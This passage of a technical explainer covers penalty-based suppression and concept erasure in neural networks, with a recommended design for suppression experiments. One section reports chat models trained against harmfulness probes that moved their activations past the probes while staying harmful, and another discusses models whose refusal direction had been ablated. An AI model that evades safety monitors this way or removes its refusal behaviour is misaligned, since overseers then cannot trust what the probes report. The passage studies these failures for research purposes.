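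Here α lists the attention weights, m is 1 for each pronoun and 0 for every other word, and αᵀm is the total attention on pronouns.

In a simple model that applied attention directly to word vectors, a penalty of λ = 0.1 reduced attention on pronouns from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.4%, whereas a model that never saw the pronouns reached 66.8%. The pronouns' vectors had grown much longer, which offset the low attention, as b did in the two-weight example. To contribute as much as before, the vectors would have had to be about 29 times as long.

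A second model read the words in sequence and could pass information from each word to its neighbours before applying attention. Its pronoun vectors did not grow. After training, Pruthi and colleagues set attention on the pronouns to exactly zero in both models. The simple model's accuracy fell to about 50%, so it had still been relying on that attention. The second model still got over 99% right, so it had another way to reach the answer.

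In tasks that required copying or reordering a sequence, the workaround varied with the random seed. Some models attended one or two positions away from the relevant word, much like the shifted copying heads in Şahin and colleagues' failed penalty. Others put all their attention on the first position. Researchers who identify the workaround in one run may therefore be unable to predict the workaround in another.

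### Probes at chance, concept still present

Some penalties target whatever a probe can read from a network's activations. In adversarial removal, a probe learns to predict a concept from the activations while the network learns to make the probe fail. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used this method on a network that predicted the sentiment of tweets. They tried to remove information about the race of each tweet's author, which they inferred from dialect. Guessing the author's race would be right 50% of the time.

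| Classifier predicting race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New classifier, network trained without removal | 64.5% |
| The adversarial probe, during removal | 49.0% |
| New classifier after removal, same tweets | 56.0% |
| New classifier after removal, unseen tweets | 59.7% |

The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversarial probe. Removal was only partial, although the probe's score suggested that it was complete. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that this score "cannot be trusted" without a separately trained classifier.

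A stronger penalty did not solve the problem. Tripling λ raised the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 60.2%, and the network could not learn its main task at five times the usual strength. Using five adversarial probes at once reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 54.8%.

Later methods remove more, but linear probes can miss what remains. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on fine-tuned BERT representations from three datasets. Even with the best of these methods, non-linear classifiers recovered race or gender 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, which penalizes non-linear statistical dependence, reduced recovery to about chance.

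However, a probe can score above chance even when removal succeeded. If most surgeons in a dataset are men, a probe can guess gender from profession alone. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) avoids this by training a separate probe within each task class, for example one for surgeons and one for other physicians. On a dataset of biographies, these probes could still detect the concept after most of the removal methods that passed a simple linear check.

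The same problem has appeared in chat models. In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments, no gradient passed through the detector. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes what happened when one did. The study began with two models that complied with harmful requests: a Llama-3-8B whose refusal direction had already been ablated, and a Mistral-7B without safety training. The only signal for safer behaviour was a penalty from harmfulness probes:

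max(0, 1 + z(h)),

where z(h) is the probe's score for an activation h, and positive scores indicate harm.

With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the models' activations across the probes' boundary without removing the harmful behaviour. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. But new linear probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless text about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, so the training had not erased the concept of harm. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that new probes still worked after training against toxicity probes.

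### When the penalty does the damage

The opposite error appears in the earlier model with two parallel weights, ŷ = (w₁ + w₂)x. Suppose the experimenter wants to suppress w₁, but the measurement also picks up w₂. The loss is then

L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

Both weights shrink equally, and the loss is lowest when their sum is 2/(2 + λ). At λ = 2, each weight is 0.25, so the output is half the correct value and the error is 0.25. Ablating w₁ in the ordinary model gives the same error, so both tests seem to show that w₁ is necessary, even though w₂ could have replaced it, as before, if the penalty had covered only w₁.

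### A regularizer that worked for another reason

Penalties can also affect a whole network in ways that their formula does not suggest. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with their own method. They had found that agents playing Atari games can lose capacity, meaning that they become slower to fit new targets as training goes on. To prevent this, they added extra outputs to the network and penalized their distance from a multiple of their starting values:

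L_InFeR = E_x[Σ_i (g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ₀))²].

Here g_i is an extra output, θ₀ is the set of starting weights and β is a scaling factor. The method, called InFeR, greatly improved scores on some games and slowed learning on others.

One of two explanations Lyle and colleagues tested was that the penalty preserved some useful random features for the final layer. If so, supplying random features directly should help as much. They added the outputs of an untrained network to an ordinary agent's features, but the agent did no better than usual.

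The other possibility was that the penalty slowed changes in every layer, which prevented the network's features from collapsing but made it less flexible. If so, the penalty should do less harm to a larger network in the games where it had hurt performance. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced, removed or reversed the disadvantage in those games. Lyle and colleagues concluded that InFeR works mainly by changing the learning dynamics of the whole network. The second test is less direct than the first, because extra width might also offset other kinds of harm.

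A suppression penalty might reduce a network's general capacity to learn, and a behaviour could then fail to appear for that reason. To measure this capacity, Lyle and colleagues trained copies of an agent for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the outputs of random networks, then recorded the remaining error. If a suppressed model had a larger error on these unrelated targets than an unpenalized one, the penalty would have damaged more than the signature it targeted.

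### Smaller updates

A penalty may also change how fast a network learns. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, is a well-known case. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) showed that when normalization cancels the scale of the weights, this penalty does not restrict what the network can compute. It changes the effective learning rate, which is roughly proportional to

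η / ‖θ‖²,

where η is the nominal rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of a layer's weight vector. Doubling the weights cuts the effective rate to a quarter. In the experiments of *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), this effect explained nearly all of the improvement that weight decay brought on new data.

A large penalty can also slow learning directly, because many training runs limit the length of the gradient. Suppose the limit is 1, the task's gradient has length 1, and the penalty adds a gradient of length 9 at right angles to it. The combined gradient has length of about 9.06, and scaling it down to 1 shrinks the task's part to about 0.11, so the model learns the task at about a ninth of the usual speed, whatever the penalty targets.

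### Entangled features

Removing a concept can also remove information that correlates with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed this with classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it never varied in their training data. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They then removed the concept with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction.

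Removing the concept should have had no effect, because the classifier did not rely on negation words. But accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept correlated with the task in the data used for removal, and this drop could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier did rely on them.

The error comes from the probe. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use task features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose an activation is (p, g), where p encodes profession and g encodes gender. The correct gender direction is (0, 1), but the probe finds (0.6, 0.8). Deleting this direction changes the first number from p to

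0.64p − 0.48g.

A classifier that uses only the first number now has a weaker signal for profession and has begun to depend on gender. Adversarial removal, which is applied during training, also made a classifier start using a concept it had not used before.

Better removal methods avoid unnecessary damage, but they cannot remove a concept without also damaging information that overlaps with it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this by making one feature increasingly dependent on the erased concept. As the dependence grew, the feature became harder to recover after erasure, while independent features survived almost perfectly. The amount of overlap also varies between models. When Akbari and colleagues erased gender from representations of biographies, accuracy on profession fell only slightly for DeepSeek but more for BERT.

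### A minimum design

A convincing suppression experiment needs at least these parts:

1. An unpenalized run with the same data, length and starting weights.
2. A matched control that penalizes an irrelevant target and raises the task loss by the same amount.
3. Several penalty strengths, each with several seeds.
4. New linear and non-linear probes, trained on the suppressed model.
5. A second ablation, this time on the suppressed model.
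6. Training that continues well after the behaviour first disappears or levels off.
7. Tests of general ability and, for refusal, of over-refusal.

The matched control is the hardest part to get right, because a penalty on random features may barely interfere with training, as probably happened in BLOCK-EM. The experimenter can adjust the control's λ until both runs have the same task loss, but that loss should exclude examples of the behaviour under test. If it included refusals, raising the control's λ to match it could make the control lose refusal too, which would hide any effect specific to the signature. HAPAX could match its control more simply, by leaving out the same number of tokens at random.

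An ablation study of BERT shows how much the control can matter. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed grammatical information and measured how often the model still predicted the right word, which it normally did 94.1% of the time. They compared INLP with mean projection, which removes only one direction per grammatical class.

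| Method | Information removed | Number of projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Grammatical relations | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| INLP | Detailed word classes | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| INLP | Broad word classes | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | Grammatical relations | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Mean projection | Detailed word classes | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
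| Mean projection | Broad word classes | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the first two rows, accuracy collapsed, but random projections did even more damage, so these results provide no evidence that BERT uses the information. The much smaller drops from mean projection are better evidence because random projections had almost no effect there. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model. Accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection, but only to 87% after INLP had removed grammatical relations, so INLP had destroyed other information too. A suppression experiment could similarly restore the signature and check whether the behaviour returns.

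The second ablation should remove the original signature first. If the behaviour then disappears, the model still depends on the original route, perhaps at a smaller scale, as Pruthi and colleagues' simple model did. If the behaviour survives, the mechanism may have moved, as refusal seems to have done in DeepRefusal, so the experimenter should search the suppressed model for a new signature and remove that too.

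General benchmarks can miss damage that affects only the behaviour under test. In the study of harmfulness probes, the selected models kept at least 95% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their answers were disrupted text. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Ablating the refusal direction from these models barely changed how harmful their answers were, perhaps because they hardly used refusal anyway. Researchers should therefore read the answers as well as score them.

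### Reading one result

Suppose three chat models receive the same fine-tuning, and the two penalties raise the loss on harmless examples by the same amount. These figures are invented:

| Penalty during training | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| On the refusal direction | 60% |
| On a random direction (matched control) | 62% |

Penalizing the refusal direction lowered refusal by 35 percentage points (first two rows), but the control penalty lowered it by 33, so only 2 points might be specific to the refusal direction. That difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 3 points with 500 test requests per model, before counting variation between seeds. The result is therefore no evidence that the direction is necessary for learning to refuse.

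This result also doesn't show that the direction is unnecessary, because the two penalties could have reduced refusal by similar amounts for different reasons. The 60% refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the suppressed model refuses harmless requests. If it refuses 58% of them, it can barely distinguish them from harmful ones, but if it refuses only 5%, it still recognises many harmful requests.

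The next step would be to weaken both penalties, keeping the performance loss from each equal, until the control refuses nearly as often as the unpenalized model. If the control then refuses 93% of harmful requests and the suppressed model still refuses only 60%, the drop in refusals is probably specific to suppressing the refusal direction. If both refuse about 93%, the experimenter has to check that the weaker penalty still suppresses the direction. If the new probes and the second ablation confirm that it does, this kind of fine-tuning can produce refusal without the direction.
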